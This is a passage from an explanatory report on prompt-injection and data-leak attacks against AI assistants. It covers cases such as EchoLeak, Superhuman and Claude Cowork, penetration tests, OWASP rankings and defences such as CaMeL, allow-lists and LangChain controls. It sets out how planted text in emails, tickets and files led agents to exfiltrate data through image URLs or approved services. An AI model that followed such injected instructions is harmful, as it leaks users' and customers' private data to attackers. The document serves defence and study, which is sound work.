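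The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open a link, though they must still ask Copilot a question that retrieves the email. An earlier version needed a click, and another worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site.

Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the chat history and any documents it had fetched. The attack copied data without changing it, so the potential loss was disclosure through exfiltration, although Ravia describes it as a complete compromise of "data integrity".

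Aim's researchers told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The researchers published their findings in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and cites Microsoft's advisory that nobody had exploited it in the wild and customers didn't need to do anything. The GCVE record marks Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, which means Microsoft could fix the flaw on its own servers.

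Ravia also reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft is in the best position to know because it runs the service, but outsiders cannot verify this independently.

In June 2026, after the fix, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) described another disclosure flaw in Copilot. The flaw, CVE-2026-42824, let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network through command injection.

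### Similar flaws in other assistants

Willison has collected other demonstrations against live products, including the Salesforce and Claude web-tool cases described earlier. The table lists three more.

| Product | Entry point | Channel | Data exposed | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor connected to Jira, August 2025 | Support ticket | Web request | A login token in a code repository | Called it a known issue |
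| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | Web page | The agent's browser | Code and Amazon cloud credentials | Listed such leaks as known issues |
| Superhuman, January 2026 | Email | A Google Form | Text from dozens of other emails | Fixed it |

The Superhuman attack closely resembles EchoLeak, since the instruction arrived in an email and the data was sent out through an image URL. But the Superhuman user had asked for a summary of recent mail, so the attacker didn't have to guess what topic the user would ask about. The exposed emails included financial, legal and medical information.

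Two assistants that work with a user's files had similar problems. In January 2026, researchers showed that injected text could make Claude Cowork upload files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's file service. Claude Cowork limited which sites the agent could contact, but Anthropic's site was allowed. In May, researchers found that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send the user an email containing images that leaked links for downloading the user's files without a login.

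Willison mentions no victims in these five cases. The demonstrations show that data could have leaked until the company fixed the flaw or the user changed the setup, but not that it did.

### The shop chatbot that gave out other customers' details

The shop chatbot mentioned earlier did leak real customers' data. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian take the case from a November 2025 article by Sumit Shah, who found the flaw. The chatbot revealed the data in its reply to input from the public chat window.

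The model took the order number from a customer's message and passed it to a lookup function, which fetched the order without checking who was asking. Shah received other customers' email addresses and full shipping details, sometimes for several orders at once.

Each order number was a fixed prefix followed by six digits, so there were at most a million possible numbers. The chatbot didn't limit how quickly someone could ask, so a program checking one order a second could try every number in under 12 days. Shah's title puts the number of exposed records in the thousands, though that doesn't mean anyone copied them. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian don't report that criminals also found the flaw.

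The underlying fault was the missing authorisation check. A web page with an order-number field would have leaked the same details if it had used the same lookup function. The model made the flaw easier to exploit by accepting requests in ordinary English, and it could not reliably determine who owned an order.

### Quarkslab's test of a LangChain assistant

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, November 2026) describes a simulated attack by the security company Quarkslab on a customer's support assistant, which was built with LangChain and had not yet gone into production. The testers used the assistant's chat window and received the data in its replies.

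Their first 129 attempts failed. All of them asked the assistant, in one way or another, to say something about itself. The testers made more than 200 attempts in total, and some of the later ones, which took a different approach, got the assistant to disclose:

- the agents it was made of and the router that chose between them
- its tool calls, including their arguments
- the documents it had retrieved, with their metadata, including internal procedures written for support staff
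- the output of its safety classifier

The assistant never disclosed its system prompt. Nobody was harmed, because the customer had agreed to the test and the assistant was not yet in public use. The same disclosures from a live assistant could have helped an attacker plan a second attack, since they reveal which tools exist and what arguments each one accepts.

El Yadini doesn't blame LangChain, which the article describes as passing messages between the model and the other components. The protection that failed was an instruction in the assistant's system prompt. It applied to the user's question but not to the answer, so a harmless-looking question could still produce a reply full of internal data. In a replica that Quarkslab built to explain the flaw, the application's own code sends the model's output to the user unchanged. El Yadini therefore recommends filtering the output.

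That is a fair defence of the framework, because LangChain can't know which parts of a reply a company considers confidential. But the test doesn't show how common this flaw is among LangChain assistants. The replica, a support assistant for an invented health insurer, shows how the leak works but not how often an attempt succeeds. It runs on GPT-4.1 mini, and the model behind the customer's assistant is unknown.

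### What other testers found

A more serious leak required no prompt injection. In Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness*, a tester describes repeatedly trying and failing to bypass the restrictions on a client's public chatbot. The chatbot then offered to fetch the first 100 entries of a database table. The tester accepted and received 100 rows of highly sensitive customer data. The client took the chatbot offline the same day.

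As in the shop's case, the chatbot had access to records that its users had no right to see. Its resistance to prompt injection made no difference, because fetching records was part of its intended function.

Other security companies have traced serious flaws to the software around the model:

- Praetorian's *As Strong As Your Weakest Parameter* describes a chatbot that answered logged-in users' questions from a knowledge base. A single wrongly configured parameter in its connection to the AI service created a critical vulnerability.
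- SRLabs reviewed a large enterprise's public assistant and found the address of its server in the web page's code. The server was running in debug mode, a setting meant for development.
- Quarkslab's *From Prompt to Pwned* describes an application that trusted its model's output. That was the first step in a chain of flaws that ended with the testers in complete control.

Security companies choose which findings to publish and have a commercial interest in alarming ones, so these cases can't show how common each fault is. They do show that a chatbot can leak data even if its model refuses every injected instruction. A count of prompt injection incidents would leave out such leaks.

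### Why OWASP ranks prompt injection first

The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the ten biggest security risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection ranked first again in the August 4, 2026 edition. However, OWASP acknowledged that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026).

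The difference comes from how OWASP compiles the list. According to Cyber Security News, practitioners' votes count for about 75% of the ranking and incident data for about 25%. If each risk were scored out of ten on both, a hypothetical risk with 10 for votes and 0 for incidents would total 7.5, while one with 6 for votes and 10 for incidents would total only 7. A risk can therefore rank first with hardly any recorded incidents.

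The incident data may include flaws that nobody exploited, because its 7,714 cases come from public vulnerability databases as well as collections of reported harms. Of those cases, 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

Databases also differ in what they count. OECD's *Vulnerability in GenAI Chatbots Exposed by Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) classifies a set of demonstrated attacks as a hazard, not an incident, because nobody had reported any harm. That database might also label EchoLeak a hazard, while a vulnerability database lists it as a critical flaw.

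A single case can also fit several OWASP categories. Ravia lists three for EchoLeak before choosing prompt injection as the best fit. Sensitive information disclosure came second on the 2026 list, and OWASP found practitioners' concern about it closely matched the recorded incidents. If some of those leaks began with injected text, the count for prompt injection would be too low.

SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists vector and embedding weaknesses, which are closely tied to RAG, in ninth place. Excessive agency rose from sixth on the previous list to third. It covers assistants with more tools, permissions or independence than they need.

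### Why are there so few confirmed cases?

OWASP explains the low count by saying that companies work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases and "the public count understates the risk". In an interview with ReversingLabs, Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, treats the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

The tests give this some support. The assistant used by Quarkslab's customer refused 129 attempts in a row, and Black Lantern's tester never got past the chatbot's restrictions. But both assistants went on to disclose internal or customer data. EchoLeak also bypassed several of Microsoft's safeguards, including the injection detector, the removal of external links and the limits on images.

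Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, is less confident than Patel. Fogel calls prompt injection an unsolved problem and says that lists of approved commands have sometimes helped attackers because the commands they needed were already on the list (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

Another possibility is that few criminals have tried. They have easier options, such as stolen passwords and servers with known flaws, and an indirect attack may fail because the search never retrieves the planted text. The hidden text Zscaler found shows that some attackers are now trying, but not how many.

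Some thefts may also go unnoticed, because copying data leaves the original records in place. The EchoLeak email included an instruction for Copilot not to cite the email as a source.

A study that wasn't about prompt injection suggests that AI companies can miss leaks. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the researcher HD Moore sent AI services about two million prompts between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained a unique fake secret, such as a password, and went to only one provider, so if anyone tried to use a secret, Moore could tell which provider had leaked it. Three providers had suffered breaches without knowing it. A company that misses a breach of its own systems could easily miss a single record sent out in an image URL.

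Companies that do notice a theft may not disclose it. Quarkslab withheld its customer's name for confidentiality, and a company that has lost data has more reason to stay quiet. New rules may do little to change this. Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems* that Europe's newest duty to report security problems, which took effect on September 11, 2026, is not aimed at such cases.

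Strong defences, a lack of attackers, undetected thefts and unreported thefts could each explain the low count, so the count alone can't show which explanation is right. Strong defences have the weakest support as a complete explanation, because persistent testers so often get data out. Figures on how many attempts companies detect and block would help. Operators could also use Moore's method by adding unique fake credentials to their own knowledge bases and watching for attempts to use them.

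## Which defences limit the loss, and at what cost?

Some defences make the model less likely to follow an injected instruction, which lowers P(obeyed) in the risk formula given earlier. Others restrict the application's tools and permissions, which lowers P(works) and limits the damage if the model does follow one. Ordinary code can reduce P(works) to zero for a particular kind of loss, such as the deletion of records. No known method guarantees that a model that reads untrusted text will never follow an injected instruction.

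### Making the model less likely to obey

Prompt wording is the easiest defence to add to an existing application. Spotlighting, described earlier, marks untrusted text, and sandwich prompting repeats the user's task after that text (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). Both work only if the model follows the wording. In the TicketOracle experiment, a stricter prompt stopped every typed attack, but Llama 3.3 still followed the planted review all ten times.

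An injection classifier is a separate model that checks text before the main model reads it. Some also edit the text. DataFilter, for instance, uses the user's request to decide which parts of a document are injected instructions and removes only those. The attacker has to fool two models, which is harder but still possible, since the EchoLeak attack got past Microsoft's detector.

Classifiers also raise false alarms, which can outnumber correct detections because planted text is rare. Suppose a knowledge base has 100,000 chunks, ten of them planted, and a classifier blocks 90% of planted chunks and 1% of clean ones. It would block nine planted chunks and about 1,000 clean ones.

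A classifier that gives one verdict for a whole message may also miss a forbidden request that accompanies an allowed one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* considers a furniture shop's chatbot with a filter that rejects questions on other topics. An attacker may get an unrelated request past the filter by adding a furniture question to the same message.

Model companies also train their models to give instructions in retrieved text less weight than the user's. A developer gets this protection by choosing a resistant model, though that model may cost more to run.

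### Why a low success rate can mislead

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures. The table shows results for three of its 2026 models. VentureBeat reported the results for Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) reported those for the other two.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
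| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, attacks that adapt to the model | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, attacks that adapt to the model | 0.41% |

The same model can be very hard to attack in one setting and fairly easy in another, so a good score on one benchmark doesn't show how well it resists attacks elsewhere. Claude Mythos 5 set a record on Gray Swan's benchmark, but Anthropic placed it between two of its earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests.

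An average success rate also gives every attack equal weight, but an attacker needs only one that works. If 99 of the 100 injected texts in a test always fail and one always succeeds, the average is 1%, yet an attacker who finds the successful text can reuse it. The attacker can also search privately, using a paid account with the same model, so the victim's application receives only the finished attack.

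Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt against Fable 5 had an independent 0.41% chance of succeeding, an attacker with 200 attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure could be much lower, because an attack that fails once tends to fail again.

A model that resists injected instructions is still worth having. In the earlier example of the planted support ticket, if the model obeyed 0.4% of the time instead of 10%, the chance of at least one loss in 1,000 independent queries would fall from 92% to about 10%. Most companies would still want a more dependable defence for a database of customers' addresses.

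### Permissions tied to the person asking

The application can keep the shop's support assistant from becoming a confused deputy by taking the employee's identity from the login session and passing it to each tool without involving the model. The tool then checks whether that employee is allowed to see or change a record before it returns or changes it. Injected text can still lead the model to request someone else's file, but it can't affect the check.

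Access control stops users from seeing or changing records they have no right to. It doesn't protect records the user is allowed to access, like the salary list in the earlier example of a manager's assistant. The main drawback is the work of writing down who may see what and keeping those rules up to date.

Document search needs its own permission check because similarity scores don't depend on who is asking. Auth0, which sells login and permission software, demonstrates one for a LangChain agent. The application checks whether the user is allowed to read the document behind each retrieved chunk, and passes only the permitted chunks to the model. If the search returns four chunks from four documents and the user is allowed to read only one of them, the model gets a single chunk, so the application may need to search for more. The check keeps one customer's ticket out of another's answer,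 but it doesn't stop a planted document that the user is allowed to read.

The application's own account should also have few permissions. Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* recommends giving each agent a separate account, and giving an agent that only reads the database a viewer role rather than an administrator role. If several agents share an account, each has every permission that any of them needs.

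### Narrow tools instead of free-form SQL and web addresses

A tool that accepts any SQL query lets the model do anything the database account can do. A narrow tool limits the model to one task. For example, a `get_order` tool could take an order number and insert it as a value into a query that the developer wrote in advance. The model then cannot use that tool to delete records or list all customers.

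The same approach works for web requests. If TicketOracle's tool had accepted only a concert's ID and built the address in code, the attacker could not have supplied the address of the internal administrative service.

Narrow tools prevent data from being altered, destroyed or disclosed to the extent that no tool can perform the harmful operation. They still need permission checks. The order lookup in the live shop chatbot was narrow, but it leaked customers' details because it didn't check permissions.

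The developer gives up flexibility, because narrow tools answer only the questions they were built for, whereas a chatbot that writes its own SQL can answer a question that nobody anticipated. *Design Patterns* describes the same trade-off for an assistant that organises files. With a fixed set of commands, the assistant is immune to instructions in the files because it never reads the files, but it loses most of its ability to find them from a vague description.

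### Closing the routes out

An outbound allow-list contains the destinations that an application may contact. A proxy, a server that all of the application's traffic passes through, blocks traffic to any other destination. The chat page needs a similar list, because the user's browser loads images without going through the proxy.

Allow-lists stop exfiltration to unlisted servers. They don't prevent deletion of records or disclosure inside the company, and they fail if an attacker can collect data through an approved destination, as in the EchoLeak and Claude Cowork attacks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an application is allowed to send email, injected text can also make it put private data in a plausible message. The developer would have to restrict the recipients too.

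A short list of allowed sites barely limits an assistant that only answers questions about company documents. A research assistant needs the open web, so it can't be restricted to a short list and still has a way to leak data.

Output filters check the model's reply before anyone sees it. They can remove images and links, hide card numbers or block internal documents. But a filter that looks for 16-digit numbers will miss one spelled out in words, and *Design Patterns* warns that an attacker can hide data in characters that don't appear on screen. Filters can also hinder legitimate work, since a support employee may need the phone number that the filter hides.

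Some privacy filters don't prevent exfiltration. One in LangChain's JavaScript version replaces a social security number with a placeholder before the model sees it, and restores the number when the model passes the placeholder to a tool. LangChain describes the filter as protecting data only from the model's provider. Injected text could therefore make the model put the placeholder in an email, and the email tool would send the real number.

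### Sandboxes for code

A sandbox is an isolated environment that runs a model's code without access to the application's files, passwords or environment variables, so injected code can't read the server's API keys or delete its files. *Design Patterns* judges that sandboxing a database assistant's Python interpreter doesn't make the assistant less useful, which is unusual among these defences. However, sandboxes cost money for as long as they run.

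LangChain's *Sandboxes* guide warns that an attacker can still make an agent read files inside a sandbox and send them out over the network. It therefore tells developers to block network access when the agent doesn't need it and never to put secrets in a sandbox, even short-lived ones. A tool outside the sandbox can hold any password the agent needs. An attacker might still misuse that tool through injected text, but couldn't copy the password.

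By default, LangChain gives each conversation its own sandbox. Developers can instead share one sandbox among all conversations with the same assistant, so files persist from one conversation to the next. If those conversations belong to different users, text injected into one could cause the assistant to access files left by another.

### Human approval and backups

An approval step pauses the agent before it runs a tool so that a person can review the tool's name and arguments and decide whether to go ahead. This can stop deletion, alteration and exfiltration through tools if the reviewer notices the problem. It doesn't stop data from leaving through an image in the assistant's reply, because the image isn't a tool call and doesn't trigger the approval step.

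Having a person approve every tool call takes a lot of attention. If employees ask 1,000 questions a day, each question leads to two tool calls and each review takes 15 seconds, the reviews take more than eight hours a day. *Design Patterns* warns that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and that even careful ones could miss data hidden in invisible characters.

Reviewing only risky actions saves time, but it isn't always obvious which actions are risky. Even an email to a colleague, which keeps the data within the company, can be risky. In the paper's example, injected text makes the assistant email a colleague and ask them to approve a sensitive action or ignore an alert.

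Backups limit the loss after data is deleted or falsified, but they don't help when it is disclosed. If the shop backs up its tickets at midnight and an attacker deletes them at 4 p.m., the shop loses 16 hours of tickets. False records are harder to repair. If nobody notices them for a month, the recent backups contain them too, so the shop also needs older copies and a log of who changed what. The assistant's account must not be able to delete the copies or the log.

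### Six designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

All these limits can be used with an ordinary agent loop, in which retrieved text influences the next tool call. *Design Patterns* proposes changing the loop itself so that once a model has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful effects. The paper describes six ways to do this.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
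|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees their results | Planted text can do nothing, but a user's prompt can trigger any action in the set |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change the arguments, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted result, such as yes or no | Change the result for its own document |
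| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never reads untrusted text, and another reads it but has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model produces |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and passes untrusted text to isolated models | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the initial query, but not the reply |

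Suppose a user asks an assistant to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. An ordinary agent reads every file, and one of them could contain an instruction to send other documents to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Instructions in a malicious file can cause that file to be wrongly included as an invoice, but they can't add a recipient or request another file.

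These designs suit tasks whose steps don't depend on what the documents say. A database assistant that never reads its query results, for example, can't tell whether they answer the question or whether it should try again. The paper accepts this limitation, arguing that agents built for arbitrary tasks are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model.

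### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns with labels on data. A privileged model writes a program, and a quarantined model reads the untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and checks the labels.

Suppose an employee of the shop asks the assistant to summarise today's tickets about late deliveries and email the summary to Dana, the delivery manager. One ticket contains an instruction to send customer records to an attacker. The privileged model sees the request and the tool descriptions, but no tickets, and writes a program like this:

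```
tickets = search_tickets("late delivery", "today")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these tickets", tickets)
send_email(to="Dana", body=summary)
```

The interpreter then runs it:

1. It searches the tickets and stores the results in the variable `tickets`. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later design that builds on CaMeL, the labels on each value record where it came from and who may read it. Here the source is customers and the permitted readers are the support staff, including Dana.
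2. It gives the tickets to the quarantined model, which reads the attacker's instruction and may try to follow it. That model has no tools, so it can only return text.
3. It stores the text in `summary`, which inherits the labels of `tickets`.
4. Before sending the email, it checks the security policy. Dana may read the tickets, so the email goes out.

The attack fails because no line of the program looks up customer records or writes to the attacker, and the privileged model never received the instruction that might have made it add one. The summary may still be wrong, because the attacker's ticket can mislead the quarantined model.

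The labels matter when the attacker can influence an argument. If the employee had asked the assistant to send the summary to the address in the latest ticket, the program would take the recipient from text that the attacker wrote. The steps would run in the planned order, but the summary would go to the attacker. The policy check can prevent this because the attacker isn't on the list of permitted readers.

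### How well CaMeL works

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections, and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) examines the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, a document directed a payment, a case CaMeL's designers had excluded from the attacks they meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack. Three other systems of this kind had trouble with similar cases. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a document says, tracking where the data came from can't distinguish an attack from the task.

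The paper's tests of CaMeL found a sharper trade-off between security and usefulness than the original evaluation did. CaMeL blocked every attack with its security policies on but completed far fewer tasks, and some injections succeeded when the policies were off. In two of those cases, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program that could call any tool the file named. The paper also reports that a newer design, RANDORI, achieved near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness.

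CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and its protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2. An orchestrator requested information on job applicants from a database agent, had it summarised, and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the database ended up in the summary, which the orchestrator included in its request to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

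Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. They tested it with five models on a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents:

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Using CaMeL in each agent had already removed almost all of the measured risk, so multi-CaMeL helps mainly against attacks built to cross from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without security policies, so the results show how well the designs keep injected text from adding actions, but not how well they protect an action's arguments. Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

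### The support assistant with these defences

The shop can remove the worst outcomes of a planted ticket with defences simpler than CaMeL. The table shows these defences for an assistant that answers questions about tickets and looks up customers but doesn't need to change anything.

| Outcome | Defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Records become false or disappear | Read-only database account | Nothing, unless another tool can write |
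| An employee sees records they have no right to see | Tools check the employee's own permissions | Records the employee may see can appear unasked |
| The attacker receives records | No outbound tools, and a chat page that shows no outside images or links | An employee could still be tricked into passing data on |
| An employee gets a false answer | None of these | The full risk |

With these settings, the assistant no longer meets the conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta because it cannot communicate externally. Employees lose clickable links and pictures in the chat, which is a minor inconvenience in an internal tool. Text written by customers can still cause false answers because the assistant has to read it.

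A read-only account would not work if the shop wants the assistant to change delivery addresses. A narrow tool could instead limit each call to one order and one address, and an approval step could show the employee the old and new addresses. Injected text could still make the assistant propose a false address, and the employee would have to notice it. A log of changes would let the shop restore the old address, but not recover a parcel already sent to the wrong one.

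### What LangChain provides

LangChain offers several of these controls, but developers must enable and configure them. In its security policy, LangChain advises developers to assume that a model may use its credentials in any way those credentials allow, and to combine several layers of defence.

| Control | Default | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Off | Add the middleware, list the tools that need approval, and save the agent's state while it waits |
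| Personal-data filter | Off | Add it, then extend it from users' messages to replies and tool results |
| File rules in Deep Agents | Access allowed | Write rules that deny access, and protect custom tools separately |
| Sandbox | Off | Choose a provider, keep secrets out and restrict the network |

LangChain's *Guardrails* guide shows that the personal-data filter, once added, checks only what the user types by default, so it would miss a customer's card number in a tool result or in the model's reply. The filter can also detect web addresses. Turning that on for replies might remove an attacker's image link, along with every legitimate link.

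The guide lists blocking prompt injection as a use of guardrails, but the two built-in guardrails it describes are the personal-data filter and human approval. A developer who wants an injection classifier has to add one. The guide's example of a custom filter checks only the first message of a conversation for banned words, so it would never check a retrieved document.

The approval step pauses only for the tools the developer lists. Developers can also add a condition, such as pausing only for emails to outside addresses. LangChain warns that this condition runs again after the reviewer answers. If the result changes, the tool may run even though the reviewer rejected the call.

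The file rules have gaps too. According to LangChain's *Permissions* guide, they cover only the built-in file tools, not custom tools, MCP tools or commands in a sandbox. Only the first matching rule applies, so a rule allowing access to a whole folder overrides a later one denying access to the password file inside it. Developers can also give an agent a shell on their own machine with no isolation, which LangChain considers unsuitable for production or untrusted input.

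LangChain can pass the user's identity to a tool without showing it to the model, as in the financial-assistant example, but developers must write the per-user permission check themselves. They must also set the database permissions. LangChain's *create_sql_agent* page, which documents an older ready-made agent, warns that the agent can run any SQL and tells developers to set read-only access and time limits in the database itself.

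That advice matters because some of the older agent's settings look like protections but aren't. Praxen's *LangChain SQL Agent Analysis Report* (2026), an automated review of the agent's code, found that a developer can give the agent a list of permitted tables, but the list only controls which tables the agent describes to the model. The agent will still run a query on any table the database account can read. Unlike the query tool in the current Python tutorial, it also commits its changes, so if a command alters a record, the change is permanent. The code that runs the queries keeps no log, so the shop would need the database's own records to find out what an attacker had changed.
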